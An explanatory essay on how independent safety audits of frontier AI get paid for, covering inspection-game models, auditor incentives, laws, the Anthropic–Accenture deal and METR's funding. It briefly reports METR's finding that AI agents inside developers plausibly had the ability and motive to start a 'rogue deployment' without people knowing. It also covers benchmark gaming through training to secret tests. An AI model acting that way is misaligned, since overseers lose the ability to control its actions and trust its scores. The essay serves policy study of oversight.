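These figures are illustrative and don't describe a real developer. A developer can report honestly or overstate its model's safety. Overstating brings it g = $50 million in extra sales, but if an audit catches the overstatement, the developer loses F = $400 million in refunds, fines and lost customers. An audit costs c = $2 million, roughly the price of the Active Site trial. It detects an overstatement with probability d = 0.5 and never flags an honest report. Catching an overstatement avoids L = $1 billion of harm, and whoever paid for the audit captures a share s of that benefit. Since other people can use a published finding for free, s is usually well below 100%.

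If the payer audits a share q of reports, the developer's average gain from overstating is

g − q × d × F

The developer always overstates if this is positive and never does if it is negative. It is zero when

q = g / (d × F)

which comes to 50 / (0.5 × 400), or 25%.

If a share m of reports overstate safety, the payer's average gain from an audit is

m × d × s × L − c

which is zero when

m = c / (d × s × L)

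For a payer who captures the whole benefit, that is 2 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 0.4%.

Neither side can settle on one course of action. If the developer were always honest, the payer would stop auditing, and overstating would become profitable. But if the developer always overstated, the payer would always audit, and honesty would become the better choice. In the only equilibrium, both act unpredictably, with the payer auditing 25% of reports and the developer overstating safety in 0.4%. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) gives a general version of this result for inspectors who sometimes miss a violation. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) derives formulas of the same form for crime and policing, in which each side's rate depends entirely on the other side's payoffs.

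| Share of the benefit the payer captures | Reports audited | Reports that overstate safety | Average harm that gets through, per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0.4% | $3.5 million |
| 5% | 25% | 8% | $70 million |
| 1% | 25% | 40% | $350 million |
| 0.2% | 0% | 100% | $1 billion |

A payer with a 5% share might be one of twenty insurers who divide the benefit equally. If a payer's share is 0.2%, an audit would return only $1 million to them on average even if every report were false, so nobody buys one and the developer always overstates. This happens whenever the share is below 0.4%.

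Some reports are always overstated in this game, because otherwise audits would not be worth buying. Similarly, Grossman and Stiglitz's informed traders can profit from their information only if prices do not fully reflect it. A payer with a small stake buys audits only if overstatement is common, so the number of audits is a poor measure of honesty. Across three rows of the table, the payer always audits a quarter of all reports, while the share of overstated reports rises a hundredfold.

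If the penalty F doubles, the payer needs half as many audits to keep the developer in check, so the audit rate falls to 12.5%, but the overstatement rate doesn't change. Cheaper audits, however, make reports more honest. If the cost of an audit falls from $2 million to $200,000, a payer with a 1% share tolerates overstatement in 4% of reports instead of 40%. The game therefore predicts that system cards would be more honest if AI cut the cost of outside checks as it has cut the cost of self-assessment.

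Readers can also use it to work out how far to trust a card. With a 1% payer, a report that no audit has overturned still has about a 37% chance of being an overstatement. Displacement can last only if readers don't discount the card accordingly, and the experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests that many wouldn't, at least until they learned from experience.

### Promising audits in advance

A payer who decides case by case whether to audit has to accept some dishonesty, but can do better by announcing an audit rate and sticking to it. The survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership. If the payer commits to auditing slightly more than 25% of reports, overstating loses the developer money on average, so the developer stops doing it altogether.

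Commitment costs about $0.5 million per report, a quarter of the price of an audit. Without it, any payer with a large enough stake to make auditing worthwhile loses $4 million per report on average, including audits and its share of the harm. Commitment also brings in payers who would otherwise never audit, because it is worthwhile for anyone who would lose more than $0.5 million from a false report. This lowers the share of the harm a payer must bear for auditing to be worthwhile from 0.4% to 0.05%.

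The promise to continue auditing is hard to keep. Once the developer is honest, audits keep confirming its card, and someone reviewing the payer's budget will want to cancel the next one. A developer that expects this can start overstating again. The commitment probably has to take a form that is hard to undo, such as a multi-year contract or a legal duty.

### When the threat stops working

Audits deter overstatement only if developers who are caught face a large enough penalty. If audits detect half of all overstatements, the penalty F has to exceed $100 million, or overstating is profitable even when the payer audits every report. Below that level, audits can still be worth buying because each one may avoid some harm, but they no longer make the developer honest. Courts and regulators can impose the penalty, and customers can impose it by leaving.

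Somebody also has to act on an audit's findings. If customers ignore half of all findings, an audit prevents half as much harm and the overstatement rate doubles, from 40% to 80% for a payer with a 1% share. If they act on fewer than 40% of findings, that payer stops auditing. The penalty will probably shrink too, because customers who ignore findings don't take their business elsewhere.

The assumption that the developer knows the truth is probably the one that fits AI worst. Anthropic classed its own influence-campaign test as inconclusive, and no penalty could have made it report a clear answer it didn't have. If 5% of reports are wrong through honest error, which carries no penalty, a payer who captures the whole benefit will audit every report, because 5% is far above the 0.4% that makes an audit worthwhile. Auditing every report eliminates deliberate overstatement but misses half of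 the honest errors. For a payer with a 1% share of the benefit, honest errors replace some of the lies, so the total share of wrong reports stays at 40%, of which 35 percentage points are deliberate.

Honest mistakes are thus a steadier reason to have auditors than dishonesty is, because they persist even when a developer expects an audit. But if only developers who knew the truth face a penalty, a developer may prefer not to run a test that would reveal it.

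### Rewarding auditors for deterrence

The payer in the inspection game recovers its money only by catching overstatements. *Both eyes open* (Bova and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a government pays auditors on that basis. It models 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, all of which tend to copy whoever is doing well. An auditor can invest in good tools. In the main case, these detect 60% of unsafe development, but an auditor that buys them makes one unit less profit than a careless auditor that detects nothing. The government can't tell careful auditors from careless ones in advance, but the companies can, and they may choose to develop safely only when they face a careful one.

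A bounty for each unsafe company discourages careful auditing, even though it seems efficient for the government to pay only for results. A careful auditor deters its company from acting unsafely, so it finds nothing and ends up with a loss of 1, while a careless auditor breaks even. Auditors therefore learn not to invest in careful auditing, and companies continue to act unsafely. Bova and colleagues call this bounty an adversarial incentive and find that spending more on it doesn't reduce the risk.

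They recommend a "vigilant incentive", which means paying every auditor and taking the money back from any that missed unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 1.2, a careful auditor whose company behaves safely ends up 0.2 ahead, while a careless auditor forfeits the payment and ends up with nothing. Investing in careful checks is now worthwhile even for an auditor that never catches anyone. In the model, many auditors became careful at the risk levels where companies would otherwise cut corners against society's interest. Once the companies were behaving safely, some auditors became complacent, and unsafe development then returned.

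The repayment rule works only if the government finds out what auditors missed, as it always does in the model. A payment of 1.2 would favour careful auditors only if the government discovered more than 83% of the misses. A payment of 2 would lower that threshold to 50%, but would cost more. Bova and colleagues accept that governments would need strong monitoring of their own, so the scheme still needs someone to check the auditors' work. This is a serious weakness for frontier AI, because a danger that an auditor overlooks may stay hidden until it causes an accident.

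The benefits of paying auditors also became weaker when Bova and colleagues reduced the AI market to around 10 firms, which matters because there are few frontier developers. They also found that when risks are low and cutting corners greatly speeds up development, careful auditors slow down companies that society would rather leave alone. A government regulator with the same detection rate deterred more unsafe behaviour than private auditors did, but it caused far more of this needless delay because it kept inspecting at full strength where auditors would have lost interest.

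### Keeping the test secret

A developer that knows exactly what an auditor will examine can prepare for that and neglect everything else. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem for benchmarks. They model a developer that doesn't lie but trains its system to score well on whatever the evaluator measures. They prove that if the evaluator is unaware of some of the tasks that matter to society, no fixed, published set of tests can guarantee the best result, because the developer has no reason to work on anything outside the set.

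The proposed remedy is to draw the test at random from a private collection. A developer that doesn't know what the collection contains does best to prepare for everything it thinks might be in it. This may include dangers the developer knows about and the evaluator has never considered, so the evaluator can benefit from the developer's private knowledge without learning it. A developer would find this hard to reproduce in self-assessment because it already knows its own tests.

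How well secrecy works depends on what the developer expects the test to measure. The possible loss shrinks as those expectations get closer to what matters to society. If the developer believes the evaluator cares only about mathematics, it will train for mathematics, and hiding the questions achieves little.

Each round of checking also reveals some of the evaluator's secret tasks. A score from one random task is very noisy, and using more tasks makes the score steadier but reveals more of the collection. Truong and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the resulting loss. If 400 tasks matter and the evaluator reveals ten per round, the limit reaches 20% of its maximum after 10 rounds and 50% after 40. If the evaluator reveals one per round, the limit reaches 9% after 40 rounds.

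An evaluator can counter the leak by continually moving its tests towards whatever it has neglected, for instance after users report failures that the benchmark didn't predict. Truong and colleagues simulated this with data from 48 AI test-takers on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge benchmark. Eight skills mattered, and the evaluator began with tasks for only four. The loss kept growing over 200 rounds if the evaluator never updated its tasks, but peaked and then fell if it did. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and updating rarely, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks work by default.

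This means whoever pays has to keep paying for the threat to stay credible. A one-off grant can buy a good test, but the test surprises developers less as they see more of it. The slow part may be putting new tests into use. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years while researchers were producing hundreds a year. They also acknowledge that private benchmarks are harder for the public to audit, so readers have to take the evaluator's word for what it tested.

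## The case for letting developers pay

An evaluator that keeps replacing its secret tests needs a lasting source of funding. Supporters of letting developers pay think frontier developers are the only realistic source, because they have the money and nobody can test an unreleased model without their cooperation. Most supporters accept that an evaluator may go easy on the company that pays it. But they argue that accountants and product-testing laboratories have long worked under the same conflict of interest, and that rules on who may evaluate, and on what terms, can contain it.

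### Why the bill should go to the developer

Even an expensive check costs little compared with training the model it examines. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, between 2% and 4% of the cost of a $50 million to $100 million training run.

A developer can also get round free-riding. None of the twenty insurers in the earlier example would pay for such a trial alone. Suppose instead that twenty businesses buy a model from one developer, and each would save $200,000 by knowing the trial's result. The developer can pay for the trial and, if the result is reassuring, add $150,000 to each contract. It collects $3 million, and each customer still gains $50,000 overall.

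A developer's reason to pay for audits may also last longer than the payer's in the inspection game, who is tempted to cancel them once they keep finding nothing. A developer recovers its money when an audit finds nothing, because a clean result reassures customers. Once some developers can show clean results, customers have reason to wonder about the rest, much as Grossman's buyers assume the worst about a silent seller.

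All of this depends on customers doubting the system card. If they already trust it, an audit won't raise the price they will pay, and the developer has no more reason to buy one than anyone else does. So developer payment solves free-riding, but it doesn't stop trusted self-assessments from displacing independent checks. It also does little for people who aren't customers. A developer can't bill people for an audit because they might catch a disease that its model helped to create, so without a legal duty it will probably pay for checks on reliability and data security before checks on catastrophic risk.

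Brundage and colleagues also argue for private evaluators, whether businesses or non-profits, because without them society would have to rely on governments having enough technical expertise and moving fast enough. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms, so confidentiality need not be an obstacle. Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and they do not defend developer payment as such.

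### What a paid certifier reveals

In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), Lizzeri worked out what a certifier publishes when the certified party pays. In the model, only the seller knows what its product is worth, and it cannot prove it. A certifier can find out by testing the product. The certifier sets its fee, announces in advance what it will publish, and always keeps to the announcement.

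Suppose a product may be worth anything from $0 to $100 million, with every value equally likely. Without a certifier, buyers would offer the average, $50 million. Suppose a certifier then sells a certificate that shows only that the seller went to the certifier. If buyers assume that a seller without a certificate has a worthless product, every seller needs one. Because every seller has one, buyers learn nothing from it and still offer $50 million. The certifier can charge almost that much.

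If some products would do buyers more harm than good, the certifier reveals a little more by turning those products away, but it certifies all the others without grading them. Lizzeri shows that competing certifiers can end up revealing everything. When a rival offers to publish exact quality for a smaller fee, the best sellers switch to it. The plain certificate then stands for a lower average quality, so the next-best sellers switch too.

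For AI, this suggests that a single dominant evaluator might charge high prices and report only whether a model passed. That would still help someone worried about a catastrophe, who mainly needs to know whether a model is too dangerous to release, provided the evaluator set the threshold correctly. But an insurer setting a premium needs to know how far above the threshold the model scored, and a monopolist would have little reason to publish that.

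### When reputation keeps a certifier honest

In Lizzeri's model, the certifier never lies and its client can't suppress the result. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro dropped both assumptions in *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), a model of bond rating. A rating agency studies an investment, forms a private view and offers the issuer a rating. The issuer can buy the rating and publish it, or refuse it and pay nothing, in which case investors never see it. Some investors understand these incentives, while others take ratings at face value.

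An agency that privately thinks an investment is bad can earn a fee by calling it good, but it will lose future business if the investment fails and investors stop believing its ratings. Put simply, it stays honest only if

fee < chance of exposure × future profit lost on exposure

Inflated ratings are more likely when investors are trusting, because issuers will pay more for a good rating if more people will believe it. They are also more likely during booms, when few investments fail and a false rating is less likely to be exposed.

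Even honest evaluators' reports can mislead when clients choose which ones to publish, a practice called rating shopping. Suppose an evaluator wrongly clears a dangerous model 20% of the time. A developer that can commission three evaluators whose errors are independent, and publish only the most favourable report, will get such a model cleared 49% of the time. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro therefore find that competition between agencies can make a market less efficient. This seems to contradict Lizzeri, mainly because the two papers assume different readers. Lizzeri's buyers know what each certificate means and draw the right conclusion when one is missing, while the trusting investors in Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro don't ask which ratings the issuer turned down. The experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests that many readers of system cards would resemble the trusting investors.

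Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, which makes reputation a weaker safeguard. Suppose an evaluator earns the same profit from each of several clients, and one client asks it to soften a report. If the evaluator refuses, it loses that client. If it agrees and someone exposes it, it loses all of them. With n clients, refusing is more profitable only when the chance of exposure is greater than 1/n. That threshold is 5% for an evaluator with twenty clients and 20% for one with five, while an evaluator with a single client has no financial reason to refuse.

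The problem is worse when the evaluator does other business with the client. Suppose the evaluator with five clients also sells consulting to the one that wants a softer report, and earns four times as much from the consulting as from the audit. Refusing would now cost it as much as losing all five audit contracts. If the consulting work would survive the scandal, the evaluator would have no financial reason to refuse, even if it were certain to be exposed.

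Some evaluators would refuse anyway, out of professional pride or because they took the job to prevent harm. The calculation shows how much a developer-pays system without other safeguards would depend on such motives.

### Anthropic and Accenture

The largest test of developer payment so far began on 18 September 2026, when Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work of red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards, with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic says embedded evaluators can also check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and inform the public about risks. It says it remains responsible for the safety of its models.

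Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) describes the sums as commitments, which is stronger than Anthropic's own wording. Either way, they are very large for this field. Anthropic's share averages $200 million a year, enough for about 100 trials like Active Site's. But much of the money may go on recruitment, training and tools, so the total doesn't measure how many checks Anthropic will get.

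Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the evaluator's work directly. Anthropic said in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither exists yet, so it is defending developer payment as a stopgap. It also acknowledged that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

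Accenture also has a large commercial interest in Claude. Stanciuc notes that it was already the biggest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture, a consulting practice built around Claude, and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's own sales, even if Anthropic never complained about it.

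Other features of the deal favor honest evaluations. Accenture is an important customer of Anthropic, which gives it more bargaining power than a small non-profit would have. It also sells to many businesses and governments that would remember a scandal. It is investing its own money, which suggests it hopes to sell evaluations to other developers, and it could do that only with a credible record. Its shares rose 7% in extended trading, so investors seem to think evaluations could be a good business. Outsiders can't easily tell whether these pressures or the opposing ones will prove stronger.

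On the day of the announcement, a coalition of twelve research organisations published an open letter with a stricter view of independence. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the developer. On any ordinary reading, Accenture fails that condition. But it might also exclude many of the large professional firms that could supply evaluators quickly, since they tend to use frontier models or help clients use them.

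### Laws that send developers to auditors

Anthropic chose to hire Accenture, but another developer could choose to hire no one. Laws can create steadier demand for independent checks, though some new laws do less than advertised.

Illinois's SB 315 requires an annual audit, which goes a step beyond the laws in California and New York (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Earlier rules in those states and the European Union generally rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The developer retains the auditor, so it chooses who does the audit and would ordinarily pay for it.

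A compliance audit is narrower than a test of whether a model is dangerous, because a developer could fully follow its published safety policy even if that policy is bad.

California's two laws, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, mainly regulate the supply of auditors. SB 813 does not require anyone to have an audit, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "new audit requirements". Under the bill's full text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers need not engage an independent verification organisation to build or release an AI system. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

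SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating auditors as independent verification organisations. The agency must consider the auditors' expertise, methods and handling of conflicts of interest. It must also develop procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for example after a material misrepresentation in an audit report. The law expressly allows these organisations to take money from the party they assess, at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. Each organisation must report every year any change in its funding that bears on its independence.

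An early version of the bill would have created much stronger demand for certificates. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if someone sued a developer for injury or property damage, a certificate would have led the court to presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the other side showed otherwise. This would also have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't settle it, so developers have less to gain from a certificate and less reason to look for a lenient certifier.

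AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, an unregistered person may not sell or carry out a covered audit, defined as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register or refer a case to the Attorney General. Voluntary work like Accenture's may fall outside the definition of a covered audit, because Anthropic did not commission that work to satisfy a California statute.

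Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, an industry association, opposed both bills because it expected separate Californian standards to add to a patchwork of rules. OpenAI supported them. California may go further. Johnson's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Newsom asked a group of experts to advise him in November 2026 on whether to make developers accept embedded evaluators.

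In the European Union, demand comes from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign the safety chapter agree to appoint qualified independent evaluators to test models that pose systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. They may skip this for a model that is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search early and can't find a qualified evaluator. Because of the second exception, a shortage of evaluators weakens the commitment, so the code depends on someone having already paid to build up the profession.

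Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a federal requirement that frontier developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of their tests and risk reports. It would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ basic arithmetic operations, from companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Governments and industry would together set standards for evaluators and make sure they had funding. Reviewing a developer's evidence is easier than running new tests, but errors in that evidence are more likely to go unnoticed.

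Anthropic also argues that Congress should override state laws on these risks only if the federal law is at least as strong as the one Anthropic proposes. On that view, a weaker federal law would leave the Illinois audit duty in place.

### What insurers and business customers ask for

Without a legal duty, developers will pay for a check only if somebody they want to please asks for one. Insurers look well suited to this, because they lose money when an audit misses something. But an insurer can also protect itself by refusing to cover AI at all, and then it has no reason to ask for a check. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies.

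Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject such requests quickly. They also propose that frontier developers selling to governments be required to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. That would create a market for insurers and give developers a reason to satisfy those insurers.

Some specialist insurers link cover to testing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, for example, sells insurance for AI agents alongside its own standard, AIUC-1, which includes independent tests. Such cover can give a business a direct reason to pay for a check. It does less for catastrophic risk because the insurer's loss is capped at the policy's limit. If the limit is $50 million, a $10 billion accident costs the insurer no more than a $50 million one, so the insurer will care most about common, fairly small failures.

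Business customers already make software suppliers hire and pay outside assessors. They commonly ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountancy firm examines a supplier's security and related controls. Some also look for certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certification.

This is the best evidence that ordinary commercial demand can sustain verification paid for by developers. But the checks that customers demand examine whether a company has suitable processes and follows them. A hospital can learn something from them about whether its data will be safe, but very little about whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments use their own purchasing to fill some of this gap, with the strictest audit requirements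 in areas such as health and defence.

### Limiting the conflict of interest

A ban on fees that depend on findings is the simplest safeguard, and it has wide support. SB 813 includes one, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for one, and OpenAI says it already pays its assessors regardless of what they find. The ban keeps a developer from paying extra for favorable findings, but the developer can still hire someone else next year, which was the threat that mattered in the calculation about softened reports.

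Fixed terms with compulsory rotation address that threat. If a developer must keep and pay the same evaluator for three years and then replace it, the evaluator loses no work from that developer by refusing to soften a report. A softened report is also more likely to be exposed, because the next evaluator may find what the first one missed. But each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems, and where qualified evaluators are scarce there may be no replacement. SB 813 does not require rotation.

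A ban on other business removes the consulting work that made refusal so expensive. The AI Evaluator Forum's condition is close to an outright ban. AB 1405 is more flexible. It bars an auditor from a covered audit if a financial or business relationship "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence, which leaves the state to decide how much consulting is too much. Registered auditors also may not seek a job with the company while auditing it. Earlier versions of the bill would have kept them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but the legislature dropped that rule. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for moves in either direction between auditor and company.

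To prevent shopping, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro propose that issuers pay before they learn their rating and that every rating become public. In the example with three evaluators, a developer that could hide reports got a clean one 49% of the time. If all three evaluators must publish, the chance that every report is clean is 0.8%. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum similarly asks developers to embed several organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree, with funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

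All these rules need someone to enforce them. A licence helps because an evaluator that loses it loses every client. Without licensing, a reputation for leniency might attract some developers. But a licensing authority has to discover bad audits before it can punish them. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, similar to the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies.

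Supporters of developer payment also argue that other funders have conflicts of interest too. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum have close ties to both the AI industry and effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety. One of its examples is Page Hedley, who runs the standards organisation Guidelight and previously worked for both OpenAI and a philanthropic funder. Career histories like this show that replacing a developer's money with a foundation's would not by itself make an evaluator independent. They don't show that anyone has altered a finding, and some overlap is hard to avoid in a small field.

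Much of the danger in having developers pay comes from letting them choose their evaluators. A law could separate payment from choice by having a regulator assign an evaluator to each developer and bill the developer. The developer could then no longer shop for a lenient evaluator or threaten to replace a strict one. SB 315, SB 813 and the EU code all leave the choice with the developer.

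## The case for collective funding

If a regulator assigned evaluators and billed developers, someone would still have to decide how much checking to buy. Developers left to themselves would want little more than enough to reassure their customers. Supporters of collective funding argue that the amount should depend on what a check is worth to everyone who can use it, including people who will never buy an AI model. They want donors, taxpayers or the industry as a whole to pay.

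### How much checking is worth buying

The economist Paul Samuelson worked out the right amount of a public good in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954). Someone buying an ordinary good, such as bread, keeps buying until one more loaf is worth only what it costs. But everybody can use the same published test, so one more test is worth the total of what it is worth to each of them. A society should keep paying for tests until

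MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

where MB is the benefit of one more test to each of the n people or organisations that can use it, and MC is what that test costs.

Suppose a trial costs $2 million, and several are worth running because each can examine a different danger. The first saves each of twenty small insurers $500,000, the second saves them half as much, the third a third as much, and so on. One large insurer saves $3 million from the first trial, and its savings shrink in the same way. Together they save $13 million from the first trial, about $2.2 million from the sixth and about $1.9 million from the seventh, so six are worth funding under Samuelson's condition. If each insurer decides alone, the small ones buy none, and the large one buys only the first because a second would save it just $1.5 million. Compared with funding six trials, the group loses about $9 million in savings, after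 costs.

The gap is much wider when bystanders benefit. Suppose a test lowers the chance of an accident by one in a thousand, and the accident would cost 300 million people $100 each. The test is worth $30 million to all of them together but only ten cents to each person, so nobody will organise a market to sell it to them.

Samuelson also explained why asking people to pay what a test is worth to them would not work. People who expect to see the result whether or not they pay do best to claim that it is worth very little to them. So the money has to come from a donor who cares about other people's losses, or from a payment that people can't avoid by understating the test's value.

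### What donors have paid for

METR, the non-profit evaluator that tested GPT-5, shows that donations can raise large sums for independent checks. It received its first large grant in 2024, about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED. In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. That would pay for 37 trials like Active Site's and is seven times what Congress allowed the US government's AI testing centre for the year.

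METR's listed supporters include foundations such as Pew and Packard, the UK's AI Security Institute, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It takes no money from AI companies but does accept large numbers of free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for the use of their models.

Some of this money funded a report that no developer had much reason to pay for. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing.

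METR has become stricter about who may donate. In 2025, it still accepted donations from individual employees of frontier developers, though not from senior decision-makers, and only while such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation that an employee of a frontier developer makes or directs. This prevents a developer's money from reaching METR through the developer's staff, but it also excludes well-paid people who understand the risks unusually well.

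Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits and develop standards for them. *Fortune* reported in January 2026 that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of a planned $13 million, and that it accepted donations from non-executive employees of frontier developers. One backer was the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so at least one insurer has helped fund a public good that its competitors can also use. Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for studying how AI systems behave, also raises money from donors.

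Donors can free-ride as well. A foundation that sees others supporting METR can reasonably spend its own money on something else, and it can stop giving whenever its priorities change. The ICML study of evaluation funding found that the field already depends on a small set of funders. Salaries make this dependence harder to reduce. METR competes with frontier developers for staff, and in 2025 it complained that fundraising limited its recruitment because AI companies' pay was "skyrocketing".

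### Whether donated money buys independence

METR refuses developers' cash, but its critics do not think this makes it independent. Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, and counts the free tokens METR gets from developers as payment in kind worth millions of dollars. Free use during an evaluation is hard to see as a favour, because METR can't test a model without running it. But METR also uses free tokens for its wider research and engineering. Without them it would have to buy tokens or do less of this work, so a developer could hurt METR by cutting off the supply, much as a client can by cancelling a contract.

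Gyges also traces some of the donations back to people with a stake in Anthropic. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research organisation, and the programme got its money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that RAND would pass the money to METR, but admits to having no proof. A more ordinary explanation is that RAND and METR were already partners in the project that the Audacious Project supported. If the $10 million is part of the $71 million that METR announced in August, it is about 14% of the total. Losing that much would hurt METR, but it could probably survive.

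Personal ties trouble Gyges more than money does. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Bak-Coleman sees the same pattern across the AI Evaluator Forum. For example, a METR board member used to be a founding adviser to Transluce. He asks how people would feel if charities backed by oil money had set up the inspectors of BP and Shell.

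*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives share this concern. In 2026, METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to a researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said the researcher joined the board after the investigation had ended.

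Critics in Washington also object to METR's links to effective altruism, a movement that worries about AI catastrophe and might lead an evaluator to exaggerate the danger. Friends and investors might instead lead it to go easy on a developer. METR's finding about rogue deployments counts against the charge of leniency, because a developer would not have paid for it, but someone who suspects METR of alarmism could cite the same finding as evidence.

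AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. METR says it hires them for a similar reason, because the safety arguments it reviews increasingly depend on details of how developers train their models. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Staff write down every potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the full list would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

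That is a demanding test, but METR's own staff apply it. Bak-Coleman doubts that the public would reach the same answer. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly, which would cost little compared with $71 million and would at least leave the judgement to someone outside METR. The review would not produce more evaluators. METR has about 35 employees, by Gyges's account, and only some of them test models.

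### What governments spend

Taxes can collect money from everyone who benefits from a check, including people who gain only ten cents' worth from it. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason to involve the state. It compares auditing in nine regulated areas, including aviation, medical software and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where audits exposed sensitive information, checking was expensive, the risks were uncertain and third parties could suffer serious harm. Dangerous-capability tests of frontier models meet all of these conditions. Stein and colleagues recommend that governments run the most sensitive tests, and that private firms audit company procedures and run simpler tests under public supervision.

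Direct testing takes a lot of people. American aviation regulators had about 1,800 staff on comparable work, and regulators of medical devices had about 1,200. Stein and colleagues scaled these figures to the AI industry of 2024, which they valued at $25 billion. This gave 600 to 900 staff based on aviation and 100 to 200 based on medical devices. They conclude that a jurisdiction such as the United States would need hundreds of public auditors, but they call the estimate rough. They also describe how industries divide the work but do not measure which arrangement is most effective.

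Britain has the best-known public institute, the AI Security Institute. The government committed £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became the institute, which by 2025 reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The institute also supports METR, so some British public money pays for an evaluator that British ministers don't control.

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, had more than 125 staff in 2025, but these included lawyers, economists and policy specialists. The office buys some of the expertise it lacks. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, and METR earns a small part of its income from advising the office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. The AI Act also allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model,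 so the developer doesn't choose the evaluator.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has had far less money. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations (2026) put its 2026 budget at $10 million, out of $1.85 billion for its parent agency, and asked Congress for more. The official statement accompanying the budget, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, allows only "up to" $10 million. The letter's signatories include Workday, a large software company, and a software industry association, so businesses that could use the centre's findings were asking taxpayers to pay for them, much as Samuelson would have expected.

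### Political control and slow budgets

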